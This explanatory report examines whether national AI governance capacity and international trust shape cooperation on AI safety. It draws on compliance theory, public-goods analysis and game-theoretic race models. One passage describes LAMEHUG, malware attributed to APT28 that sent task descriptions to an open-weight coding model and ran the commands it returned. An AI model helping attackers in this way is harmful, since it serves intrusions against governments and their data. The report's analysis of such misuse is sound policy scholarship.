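# How national governance capacity and international trust shape cooperation on AI safety

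## What the claim says and what its terms mean

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Companies do much of this work through testing and safeguards. Governments matter because they can bind every company under their authority, and because a system that does harm in one country often comes from another. One common account holds that each country must be able to govern AI within its own borders and that countries must trust one another enough to act together. People who hold this view often add that the two are connected, since a government that cannot enforce a rule at home cannot credibly promise other countries to enforce it.

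A 2025 cyberattack on Ukraine illustrates the problem. On 10 July, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of emails to government bodies that impersonated ministry officials. The attachment carried a program called LAMEHUG, which relied on Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud (The Hacker News, 2025). Malware normally contains its own commands, but LAMEHUG sent the model a plain description of a task, such as copying the office documents on the machine, and ran the commands it received back. CERT-UA attributed the attack with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. Google Threat Intelligence Group made the same attribution in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) and wrote that it had never before seen malware query a language model in a live operation. When The Hacker News reported on the attack, it was not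 known how much the AI had helped the attackers.

Alibaba had released the model with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model, run it on their own machines and alter it. A developer that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse and block it. With an open model those safeguards are "effectively meaningless", the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In the Ukrainian case some safeguard was still possible, because the malware reached the model through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models and could in principle have cut off its access. Nobody can do that when hackers run the model themselves.

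It is one small case, and RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, cautions that most documented misuse so far has involved closed models. There is newer evidence that misuse of open models is becoming more common. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks. They often used open models from the company DeepSeek, though TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used.

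The Ukrainian case clearly supports the idea that risk crosses borders, but it is harder to say which country's capacity failed. China has embraced open models, so the release looks like a choice rather than a lapse. That choice has many defenders. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The Russian attackers worked for their government, and Ukraine's response team did its job by finding the malware.

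### Three claims in one

The account conflates three claims that need separate evidence. The *capacity claim* is that AI safety depends on how well each country can govern AI. The *trust claim* is that cooperation depends on how much countries trust one another. The *credibility claim* links the two by holding that a government's promises abroad are credible only to the extent that it can enforce them at home.

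The fullest recent statement of the claim is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025). A mainly Chinese group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge wrote it, with contributors from many companies, including Alibaba Cloud. The preface lists unequal governance capacity among the obstacles to international cooperation, and a later passage describes a "barrel effect": just as a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave, a regulatory gap in a single country could grow into a risk for everyone.

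The World Internet Conference group says that when some countries impose export controls and form exclusive blocs, they widen a "trust deficit", which narrows information channels and makes countries worse at assessing risks together and responding to crises. This account suits Beijing, the target of the main American export controls. An official in Washington would probably say that distrust came first and led to the controls. The group does not test either version. It cites indexes on which richer countries score higher for AI readiness, and a United Nations count in which 7 of 193 member states had joined all seven of the major AI governance initiatives while 118, most of them in the Global South, had joined none. Those 118 could be absent because they lack capacity or because they were not invited.

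*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) also discusses uneven governance capacity, but treats it as a reason to cooperate, while the World Internet Conference treats it as an obstacle. The paper asks which AI issues deserve international treatment and scores nine policy areas on four factors that push states towards it: harms that cross borders, companies moving to wherever rules are laxest, uneven governance capacity, and the need for systems and rules to work together. The Centre for Future Generations, which collaborated on the work, describes the capacity factor as creating "systemic vulnerabilities". Both views can be right, since weak regulators may increase the need for joint action and also make it less likely. Because these two effects work in opposite directions, a simple count of who cooperates with whom will not reveal much about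 capacity's effect.

Each claim also comes in three strengths, and its supporters seldom specify which one they mean. Capacity or trust might be *necessary*, so that cooperation fails without it, *sufficient*, so that cooperation requires nothing else, or only *helpful*, so that cooperation is more likely with it, other things being equal.

### Governance capacity and political will

Governance capacity is a government's ability to make rules for AI, understand the systems, check compliance and enforce the rules. It requires legal authority, expertise and money. *The limits of global AI control*, an opinion piece published by TRT World, says "Regulation is a capacity game" and warns that rules become symbolic without skilled regulators and adaptable institutions. A law on paper is therefore weak evidence of capacity. In a 2026 commentary after the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance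 in Geneva, the Atlantic Council similarly argued that governance debates often focus on whether a country has adopted a strategy or a regulation, when it is equally important to know whether the country has institutions that can carry it out. Even a good institution may supply only part of the capacity needed. An AI safety institute, a public body that tests AI systems and studies their risks, adds expertise, but the government still cannot enforce anything if nobody has the legal power to act on the institute's findings.

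Political will is a government's readiness to use the capacity it has. The United States has plenty of engineers and lawyers, yet a June 2026 executive order rejected "overly burdensome regulation", according to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026). Will can also change much faster than capacity. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. A crisis might change a cabinet's mind in a week, but training a staff of model evaluators would take longer. The distinction matters in practice because money and training help a government that wants to regulate but cannot, and do very little for one that can but does not want to.

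Whether every country needs governance capacity depends on the danger. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. These three jurisdictions therefore account for nearly all training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and a weak regulator elsewhere matters little to how companies train it. The World Internet Conference group partly concedes this when it asks the leading developers to carry responsibility for frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with the barrel analogy. Fraud and cyberattacks, however, can cause harm in any country, and the country harmed needs its own investigators. Mail & Guardian makes this argument for Africa and the wider Global South, where most countries use frontier models without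 building them and may still bear a disproportionate share of the damage.

Companies also complicate the necessity claim, because they can take precautions that no government has ordered. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model requires extra caution, but they share no common benchmark. Companies may not keep these promises under commercial pressure.

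The claim that capacity is sufficient is easier to reject. A capable government may lack the will to act, it cannot regulate a foreign developer directly, and it can only enforce tests that someone has worked out how to run. That leaves the weakest version of the claim, that capacity helps. Hardly anyone would deny this, so the interesting question is how much it helps.

### Trust, and confidence that comes from checking

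International trust is one government's belief, beyond what it can check, that another government will keep its promises. This includes believing both that the other government intends to keep them and that it is able to.

The credibility claim is most persuasive when trust and capacity are treated as probabilities that multiply. To take invented numbers, suppose government A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that government B is sincere, and a 50 percent chance that a sincere B would manage to hold its companies to the rule. If an insincere B would never comply, A should expect compliance with probability 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. Better relations between the two could raise that figure to 50 percent at most, while better enforcement inside B could raise it to 90 percent.

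Verification is any method one party, A, can use to check whether another, B, is keeping an agreement. The confidence it gives A differs from trust because it doesn't have to rest on A's opinion of B. But verification may not reveal much about motive. An inspector who finds a forbidden training run may be unable to tell whether B cheated or failed to control a company.

The distinction between trust and checking is important to the trust claim. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable safety pact doesn't require the two countries to trust each other, but each needs sufficient confidence that the other is also constrained. If that confidence counted as trust, the trust claim would be true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. This report uses "trust" in a narrower sense, and in that sense Wagman denies that trust is necessary.

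Trust does not look sufficient either. The United States and the United Kingdom are military allies of France, but both declined to sign a declaration on AI that 58 countries endorsed in Paris in 2025. A government can trust its partner and still dislike the terms. Trust might help in a more modest way, by letting two governments make agreements with fewer inspections and vaguer wording.

The credibility claim applies only to promises about what companies will do. A promise about the state's own conduct, such as keeping a human in charge of some military decision, requires discipline in the army but no AI regulator. Enforcement power is also not sufficient for credibility and may even reduce it, because a government that can make its laboratories comply with a treaty can also order them to continue working in secret.

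### Four levels of cooperation

How much governments need to trust each other depends on what they are trying to do together. The table ranks four levels of cooperation by what a government stands to lose if it trusts the wrong partner.

| Level | What governments do | What misplaced trust could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | Share testing tools, benchmarks and ways of evaluating models | Wasted effort, or a hint of what one's own testers can and cannot detect |
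| Reporting incidents | Tell one another about failures and misuse | Exposure of one's own weak points, with only partial reports in return |
| Mutual recognition | Accept another country's tests or certificates instead of repeating them | An unsafe system enters the market on the strength of a bad test |
| Restraint agreements | Limit, slow or pause some AI development | A rival carries on in secret and pulls ahead |

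The World Internet Conference group proposes measures at every level: a shared toolbox for safety testing, a network for sharing information about risks, recognition of test results in high-risk uses, and emergency powers to suspend hazardous research. Others separate the lower levels from the higher ones. The Atlantic Council argues that shared evaluation methods and reporting standards can go ahead now, regardless of geopolitics. Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from international work on model evaluations and incident monitoring, and lower or mixed benefits from distributing chips. Their scores measure benefit rather than trust, but they support the same early steps.

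Mutual recognition depends mostly on trust in competence, because the importing country relies on foreign testers to do their work well. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) builds a scheme around this by proposing to certify jurisdictions rather than individual firms. A certifier would, in effect, examine a country's governance capacity. Restraint agreements require trust in both competence and good intentions, and the stakes are higher.

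The ranking is only a first guess, and some cases will not fit it. A method for testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is sensitive, and a government might be more willing to accept an ally's certificate for medical software than to share that method. It is also uncertain whether cooperation at one level leads to the next. The Korea Times describes a possible path from voluntary pledges to binding rules, which assumes that modest cooperation prepares the way for more demanding kinds, but governments could just as well stop at the levels they find comfortable.

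### What would count as evidence

The capacity claim would gain support if countries that gained real enforcement powers then suffered less harm than similar countries that did not, or if regulators could identify dangerous systems they had stopped that companies would otherwise have released. It would lose support if safety depended on developers' habits and hardly varied with the regulator. Incident counts are an unreliable measure of harm. The World Internet Conference group cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, but some of that rise must reflect wider use of AI and closer attention to it. A capable government may well record more incidents than a weak one because it looks for them.

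The trust claim can be tested by comparing pairs of governments that have similar interests and a similar ability to check on each other. If the more trusting pairs cooperate more, trust contributes to cooperation. If rivals sign and keep agreements once checking improves, while they distrust each other as much as before, trust was not necessary. Trust has to be measured before cooperation begins, because successful cooperation increases trust and a later measurement would confuse the result with the cause. The claim is also about what governments believe, so citizens' opinions of a foreign country, or of their own regulator, don't measure the relevant trust.

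If the credibility claim is right, negotiators will give less weight to promises from governments with weak enforcement, and may demand a domestic law before they recognise a certificate. The claim would be weaker if governments readily accepted such promises, or if they most distrusted the states best able to enforce theirs. There is already some reason to expect such distrust. The United States and China together hold about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, neither is short of experts or money, and Wagman expects they will never trust each other on AI. If that distrust is mainly about intentions, stronger regulators on either side would do little to reduce it.

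## Theories of why states keep or break agreements

*Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010), a review of the research, notes that governments have signed tens of thousands of treaties, most of which have no strong outside body to enforce them. Lawyers and political scientists disagree about why governments keep such agreements and why they break them. A government may break an agreement because it lacks the means to comply or because it sees an advantage in cheating. If a lack of means is the usual cause, the claim that governance capacity shapes cooperation is well supported, and richer countries can improve cooperation by helping poorer ones. If most violations are deliberate, such help will achieve little unless something also makes cheating unattractive.

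### Violation as a failure of capacity

The best-known argument that states break agreements because they lack the capacity to keep them comes from *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993). Chayes and Chayes assume that governments generally try to keep their treaties, but they admit that this can't be proved statistically. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and it isn't clear how to score that record. The opposite assumption, that states keep agreements only when it benefits them, is also hard to test, because a theorist can find a selfish reason for almost any act of compliance.

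Their reasons for expecting compliance are fairly mundane. Officials are short of time, so they follow an existing rule rather than weigh its costs and benefits each time. Governments help write the treaties they sign, so the terms usually suit them to some degree. Once a treaty is in force, an official who wants to violate it has to persuade colleagues who think the law is binding.

Chayes and Chayes usually attribute violations to unclear treaty terms, limited state capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy. Capacity matters most when a treaty requires governments to change what companies and people do. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, as the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 requires. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent is much harder to keep, because the government has to pass a law, write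 detailed regulations and enforce them against power stations and drivers.

Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported how much of the chemicals they consumed. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help. Rich countries also fail to carry out agreements. The United States and West Germany had both agreed to control exports of sensitive nuclear technology, yet inspectors found that Iraq's weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in both.

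Most promises about AI safety resemble the promise on sulphur dioxide, because companies build the systems. On this theory, we should expect violations such as a regulator failing to hire enough testers, or two governments interpreting "frontier model" differently. The theory's remedies are better dispute settlement, money and technical assistance, and openness about what each government is doing. Rich countries can need help too. Chatham House points out that Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than a major AI company spends in a week, and that regulators mostly rely on what developers choose to tell them.

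The theory depends heavily on governments trusting each other. Chayes and Chayes treat incapacity and ambiguity as defences that an accused government offers, which work only if other governments believe them. Chayes and Chayes expect persistent questioning to separate honest failures from deliberate ones. Their main example is a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, and this one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. American officials raised the matter for years and tied it to progress on other agreements, until the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

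The United States stayed in the treaty throughout, so an agreement between rivals can survive a serious violation. The radar was too large to hide, which probably helped. A forbidden training run would be easier to disguise.

### Why good compliance may mean little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good and enforcement rare, but thought that Chayes and Chayes had drawn the wrong lesson. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts that reduced rehearsals have harmed her district's orchestras. She attends concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, hears equally few mistakes, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise tend to choose treaties they can comply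 with, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break.

The board member failed to measure difficulty. Downs and colleagues call the difficulty of a treaty its *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate the importance of depth with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each can gain more for a while by cheating. To deter this, each country threatens to abandon the agreement for a number of periods if the other cheats.

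In one numerical example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat never to cooperate again can support a cut of at most about 37 percent. These figures are specific to the example, but the pattern should hold wherever cheating becomes more tempting as a treaty requires more.

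The historical evidence mostly fits this argument. SALT II, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, would have let the two countries increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. When members of the world trading system took on deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators almost automatic. The arms reductions at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, since they were deep but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system behind the earlier build-up no longer existed. This explains the treaty on long-range weapons better than the ban on intermediate-range missiles, which the two governments signed in 1987, while the Soviet Union was still intact.

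Their best case against the capacity explanation is the Washington Naval Treaty, an ambitious attempt to limit warships after the First World War. The treaty limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers weighed about 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Some of the treaty's terms were vague, but these highly capable governments did not break it for lack of capacity, since a navy that can build an oversized cruiser could also have built a smaller one.

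Both sides also cite the reduction of oil pollution from tankers as a success for their theory. From 1954, an international maritime body limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but captains widely ignored the limits because nobody could watch them. In 1978 it began requiring new tankers to have separate ballast tanks instead, which keep oil out of the ballast water that ships discharge, and compliance rose to nearly 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to a rule that shipping authorities could easily monitor. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are hard to separate, because an inspector has to see a violation before anyone can punish it. For AI, the case suggests writing rules, where possible, about things that outsiders can count or inspect, such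 as hardware.

The enforcement argument gives less reason for optimism about AI agreements than Chayes and Chayes's does. Governments will probably keep agreements to share testing methods or report incidents, which require little of them, but that will be almost no evidence of whether they would keep an agreement to restrain AI development. It is also unclear who would enforce a restraint agreement. No outside body could punish the United States or China, so the most likely penalty for cheating is that the other side resumes development too. That threat is effective if both expect to benefit from restraint for years, but much weaker if a few months of cheating could produce a lasting lead, a possibility researchers have studied with formal models of AI races.

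Broader evidence tends to favour enforcement. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and meta-analysed the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked, while most others did not. Enforcement was the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed potentially able to make treaties more effective. But Hoffman and colleagues found that successful treaties worked more through socialisation and norms than through long legal processes, which seems closer to Chayes and Chayes's view.

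The study examines the effects of treaties, which can fail even if everyone complies. Members of the International Whaling Convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. An AI treaty that set the wrong danger threshold could fail in the same way.

### Information, reputation and trust

Two governments may both want an agreement and be able to keep it, yet hold back because neither knows enough about the other. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Keohane built a theory of international institutions around this problem. He assumed that states are self-interested and argued that institutions help them cooperate by supplying information. A common standard makes a breach easier to recognise, and regular reports show which governments have met the standard. Because the same governments deal with one another repeatedly, a reputation for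 cheating on one subject can make it harder for a government to reach agreements on another.

Simmons describes agreements of this kind as self-enforcing, meaning that each party complies, even without goodwill, as long as it is better off continuing than quitting. A shared register of AI incidents would be a modest institution of the kind Keohane describes, since each government could learn from it which failures the others had seen and, over time, which of them reported honestly.

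Simmons notes that reputation only weakly supports compliance where others can't easily observe behaviour, and much of AI development happens out of sight inside companies. Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary of the research by Hoffman's team, adds that complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms were not associated with greater effectiveness. This finding makes it harder to believe that information alone is enough, but it doesn't refute Keohane, because negotiators may have put such mechanisms into treaties that were likely to struggle anyway.

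The contrary view is that some trust has to come first. An institution has no information to supply until governments join it and report honestly, and the first to do so take a risk before they get any protection. Openness can expose secrets as well as good behaviour, and a report is useless to a government that assumes it is a lie. Chatham House also thinks agreements can't proceed without some shared assessment of the risks, and that governments increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence.

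Governments may be able to get around this by starting with an agreement that requires hardly any trust, as they did with ozone. The first ozone agreement, in 1985, required little more than cooperating on research and exchanging information. Two years later the parties agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. They went further partly because the science improved, and if Downs and colleagues are right that industry was already cutting back, the later steps were less demanding than they look.

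A government can also show that it is sincere by first taking a politically difficult step that an insincere government would refuse to take. Simmons reviews research in which a difficult ratification is such a signal. Passing a domestic AI law against the wishes of a powerful industry might be one too. The law would then make the government's promises to other states more credible, because it would be evidence that the government can control its companies and intends to do so.

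Peace agreements are a good test of whether trust is necessary, since the parties have recently been at war. According to Virginia Page Fortna's research, discussed by Simmons, peace lasts longer when the agreement includes demilitarised zones, joint monitoring and guarantees from outsiders. This suggests that good arrangements can partly substitute for trust. Simmons cautions that governments may design strong agreements when they are already eager to settle, in which case their eagerness could explain the peace.

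Trust alone may not be enough to make states keep their agreements. Allies presumably trust one another more than most states do, yet about 34 percent of alliance treaties over two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. Violations were more than twice as likely after a major change, such as a shift in the allies' relative power. AI could cause such shifts quickly, so even friendly states that trust each other when they sign an AI agreement may need to renegotiate it regularly.

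### AI safety as a global public good

Economists approach the same problem by asking who pays for safety and who benefits. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that nobody can be kept from using and that anyone can use without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, considers how far AI safety fits this description. Its contributors include Robert Trager and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it shares contributors with the certification proposal and the World Internet Conference report. A country or company that invests in safety bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so each is tempted to leave the expense to others, and together they spend too little.

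How much one country's capacity matters depends on how the contributions combine, and there are three main possibilities:

- **Sum.** Everyone's efforts add up, as when many countries work on common standards for assessing models. Extra effort is worth about the same wherever it comes from.
- **Best effort.** Only the most successful contribution counts. If one laboratory found a reliable way to prove that a system is safe, everyone could use it.
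- **Weakest link.** The worst performer sets the level for all, as when a disease spreads from the one country that failed to monitor it.

The World Internet Conference's barrel metaphor describes a weakest-link problem, in which the least capable country limits the safety of all. A simple calculation shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose ten countries each have developers capable of a dangerous release, and each government independently has a 0.95 probability of stopping one. The probability that all ten succeed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. If one government's probability falls to 0.5, the combined probability drops to 0.32. Restoring that government to 0.95 brings the combined probability back to 0.60, while raising one of the stronger governments to 1 increases it only to 0.33.

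A strong country might therefore gain more from funding the weak country's regulator than from funding its own. This is probably the best argument for the capacity claim, and it gives rich countries a selfish reason to offer the help that Chayes and Chayes recommend.

The result depends heavily on assuming that a release could come from any of the ten countries. Frontier development is far more concentrated than that, so the table compares the original case with one in which only three of the ten have frontier developers.

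| Regulators | Chance of stopping every release if all ten countries have developers | Chance if only three do |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed with probability 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| One outside the three falls to 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| One among the three falls to 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

The three-country version fits the development of frontier models, while the ten-country version is closer to the truth for misuse and deployment. Even for misuse and deployment, it can be an exaggeration to say that the weakest country determines how safe everyone is. A country without fraud investigators mainly exposes its own citizens, and when harms stay local, the total is the sum of the harms in each country.

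The calculation also assumes that regulators fail independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to fail together, and improving the weakest regulator would help much less than fixing the test.

Developers might respond to strict rules by moving to countries with lax ones, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". Weak regulators outside the three would then matter. But moving data centres is slow and expensive. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. Flight is a more realistic worry for smaller developers and for decisions about where to release a product.

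The concentration of AI development in a few countries has advantages for cooperation. The economist Mancur Olson observed that a few large actors may supply a public good by themselves if they gain enough from it, regardless of what others do. The United States or China could likewise decide that safety standards are worth having for its own protection. Blomquist and colleagues also note that these countries are rivals and may race one another. They worry, too, that calling safety everyone's responsibility places too little of it on the leading developers.

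Best-effort goods also require the winner to be willing to share. Some safety research, such as work on how models function internally, can also make models more capable, so a government may keep a useful discovery from a rival even though sharing it would make both safer. Tools for monitoring harmful content and procedures for reporting incidents are easier to separate from capabilities, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest identifying such work so that countries can share it without giving away an advantage.

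### Power, interest and crisis

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and interest, doubt the assumption made so far that governments want to cooperate but have trouble doing so. Chatham House's account of AI fits the realist view quite well. In that account, the United States has little reason to accept treaty limits because it hosts many of the largest companies and can regulate them at home whenever it chooses. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Smaller powers want access to the technology, which makes them less willing to accept strict rules.

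Interests may also explain cooperation between partners. Chatham House describes Pax Silica, an American-led coalition, as an exchange of economic benefits that its organisers justify by shared supply-chain interests rather than common values. If partners cooperate for such reasons, an observer could easily attribute the results to trust when they came from a good bargain.

One way to separate the explanations is to ask whether Washington would sign a restraint agreement if it were certain that Beijing would keep it. If it would refuse, the obstacle is interest, and better relations or inspections wouldn't help much. If it would sign, the obstacle is distrust.

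Realists can point to the United Nations negotiations on the law of the sea, which the United States sponsored. After more than ten years of work, a new American administration rejected the result. But governments sometimes keep agreements even when they stand to lose by it. Between 2002 and 2006, the United States pressed other countries to promise not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and threatened to withdraw military aid from some that refused. According to research by Judith Kelley that Simmons reviews, Botswana agreed, while Costa Rica, Estonia and Australia refused and cited their existing legal obligations. Chayes and Chayes would add that years of negotiation can change what a government sees as its interests.

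Chatham House considers binding coordination close to impossible under present conditions, so it doubts that this will happen quickly without a crisis. A visible disaster can create urgency, concentrate authority and weaken people who could normally block a decision. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments agreed binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had held up. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules for banks.

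Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* concludes that governments must either rethink the incentives or wait for a crisis. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) agree that rivalry and dysfunctional institutions hinder cooperation, but they think the realistic path is to strengthen existing international bodies and coordinate them better.

The precedents offer at most weak support for the crisis account. Relations between Moscow and Washington were already improving when Chernobyl happened, so the accident may not fully explain the cooperation that followed. The response to COVID-19 was far more disjointed despite the enormous harm, and Chatham House itself uses it as a cautionary tale. It also warns that the opportunity to cooperate closes as attention moves on. The claim that only a crisis can bring states to cooperate is therefore too strong, and a crisis is not sufficient.

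The responses that worked best drew on institutions, experts and monitoring that were already in place. Chatham House therefore wants governments to draft treaties in advance and give AI safety institutes formal powers to respond in an emergency. Capacity's role here differs from the one in the original claim, because it may not lead governments to negotiate but could determine what they can agree once they do.

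Trust could matter more during a crisis than in ordinary negotiations. If an AI failure shut down a country's power grid, its government might have only hours to decide whether a rival had attacked it. Chatham House recommends direct lines between governments, like the Cold War hotlines, and warns about blaming the wrong party. A government that blamed a rival for an accident could start a confrontation, which would make cooperation harder.

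## Formal models of trust, monitoring and AI races

The theories of compliance explain why trust and monitoring might matter, but not how much of either an agreement needs. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to calculate this. But the answers are only as accurate as the payoffs assumed, and nobody has measured what a government would gain or lose in an AI race. The models are therefore more useful for identifying which assumptions a conclusion depends on than for calculating how much trust or monitoring is needed.

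### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives invented payoffs for A, where higher is better. B's payoffs mirror them.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

A likes mutual restraint best. If A races while B holds back, A's payoff is 3, because A takes the lead but with an AI system built in a hurry. A's worst outcome is holding back while B races.

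Let p be A's trust in B, measured as the probability A assigns to B's restraint. A's average payoff is 4p if it restrains and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p if it races. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. If A puts the chance of B's restraint at 60 percent, it will race, even though it would prefer both sides to hold back. B may reason the same way, so two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can end up in a race.

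Monitoring lowers the trust that A needs to hold back. Let d be the probability that a restrained state catches the other's cheating in time to start racing too, which turns the outcome into mutual racing, worth 2 to each. At d = 0.5, holding back against a racer is worth 1 on average instead of 0, and racing against a restrained rival is worth 2.5 instead of 3. The trust that A needs therefore falls from 2/3 to 0.4. In general, it is 2(1 − d)/(3 − d), which reaches zero when detection is certain.

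The result changes if a successful dash for the lead is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a short lead would become permanent. Without monitoring, A now does better by racing, even if it is certain that B will hold back. At d = 0.5, the average payoff from racing against a restrained rival drops from 5 to 3.5, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Trust then matters again, and A restrains if p is at least 2/3.

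| Chance of catching cheating in time | Trust needed if a successful dash is worth 3 | Trust needed if it is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | No amount is enough |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Trust and monitoring can therefore only partly substitute for each other. When a government gains more by cheating than by cooperating, no amount of trust helps unless the chance of detection is above one third. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom similarly argue that more demanding agreements need stronger deterrents. The one-third threshold also counts against the strongest form of the trust claim, because two governments could have excellent relations and still have good reason to race.

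Monitoring doesn't guarantee restraint either. If A is sure that B will race, holding back gives A an average of 2d, while racing gives it 2, so A races unless detection is certain. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone, and the two can stay there even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

### What can change the trust and the payoffs

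*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models how governments can try to earn more trust. In this kind of model, each state is unsure what the other wants. A trustworthy state would rather return cooperation than exploit it. For example, it might value mutual restraint at 4 and a successful dash at 3. An untrustworthy state would rather exploit cooperation, because it might value the same dash at 5.

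A trustworthy rival may still race out of fear, so believing that a rival is trustworthy is not enough reason to expect it to hold back. Suppose A sees an 80 percent chance that B is trustworthy, and an 80 percent chance that a trustworthy B would trust A enough to hold back. Then p is 0.64, which is slightly too low for restraint without monitoring, even though both beliefs are fairly optimistic.

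Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals, such as a difficult ratification, if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. In the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev took a series of often unilateral steps to withdraw Soviet power from Europe that eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers that the Soviet Union no longer wanted to expand. A government might send a similar signal about AI by opening its largest data centres to foreign inspectors before its rival agreed to do the same.

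In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. However, people playing for laboratory stakes may be more willing to take risks than a government that fears losing its military position.

The payoffs can change too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used a game with the same structure to study AI companies. In their version, a company cooperates by keeping its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and it can go on competing in other ways. They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, and the other four concern the payoffs:

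- **Shared upside:** mutual cooperation is worth more.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses less if it cooperates and others don't.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains less by exploiting others' cooperation.
- **Shared downside:** everyone does worse if nobody cooperates.

In the game where a dash is worth 3, a one-point change in any of these payoffs, such as making mutual racing worth 1 instead of 2, lowers the trust needed for restraint from 2/3 to 1/2. Fear of a race might therefore help governments avoid one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

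But in the game where a dash is worth 5, making mutual racing worse by one point has no such effect, because A would still rather race against a restrained rival. Warnings about AI will encourage cooperation more if governments believe the winner would also be in danger. A government that worries only about its rival's AI may conclude it should race faster.

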